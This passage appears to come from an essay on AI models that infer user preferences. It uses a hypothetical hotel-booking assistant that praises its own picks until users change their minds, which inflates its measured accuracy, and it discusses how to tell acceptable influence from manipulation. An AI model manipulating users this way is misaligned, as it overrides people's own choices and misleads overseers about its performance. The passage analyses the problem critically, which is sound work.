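A system that learns a user's wishes may also change them. Suppose an assistant predicts which hotel each of 100 users would prefer, and 70 of the predictions are right. It then praises its choices so warmly that 20 of the other 30 users change their minds. A later survey would show 90 percent accuracy, although the assistant had learned nothing more about the users. Researchers can avoid this error by recording people's preferences before the assistant recommends anything, much as researchers in the treatment studies questioned patients and surrogates separately.

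Some influence is welcome. A user who learns that the cheaper hotel is next to a building site may be glad to change her mind. Shah's version of the target rules out manipulation, but a user's approval can't show whether an assistant has manipulated her, because successful manipulation also produces approval. Developers therefore need another test of acceptable influence. They might take one from fraud law or from a principle such as OpenAI's aim of strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An assistant can't change the law by talking to its user, though the company that built it can still lobby the legislature.
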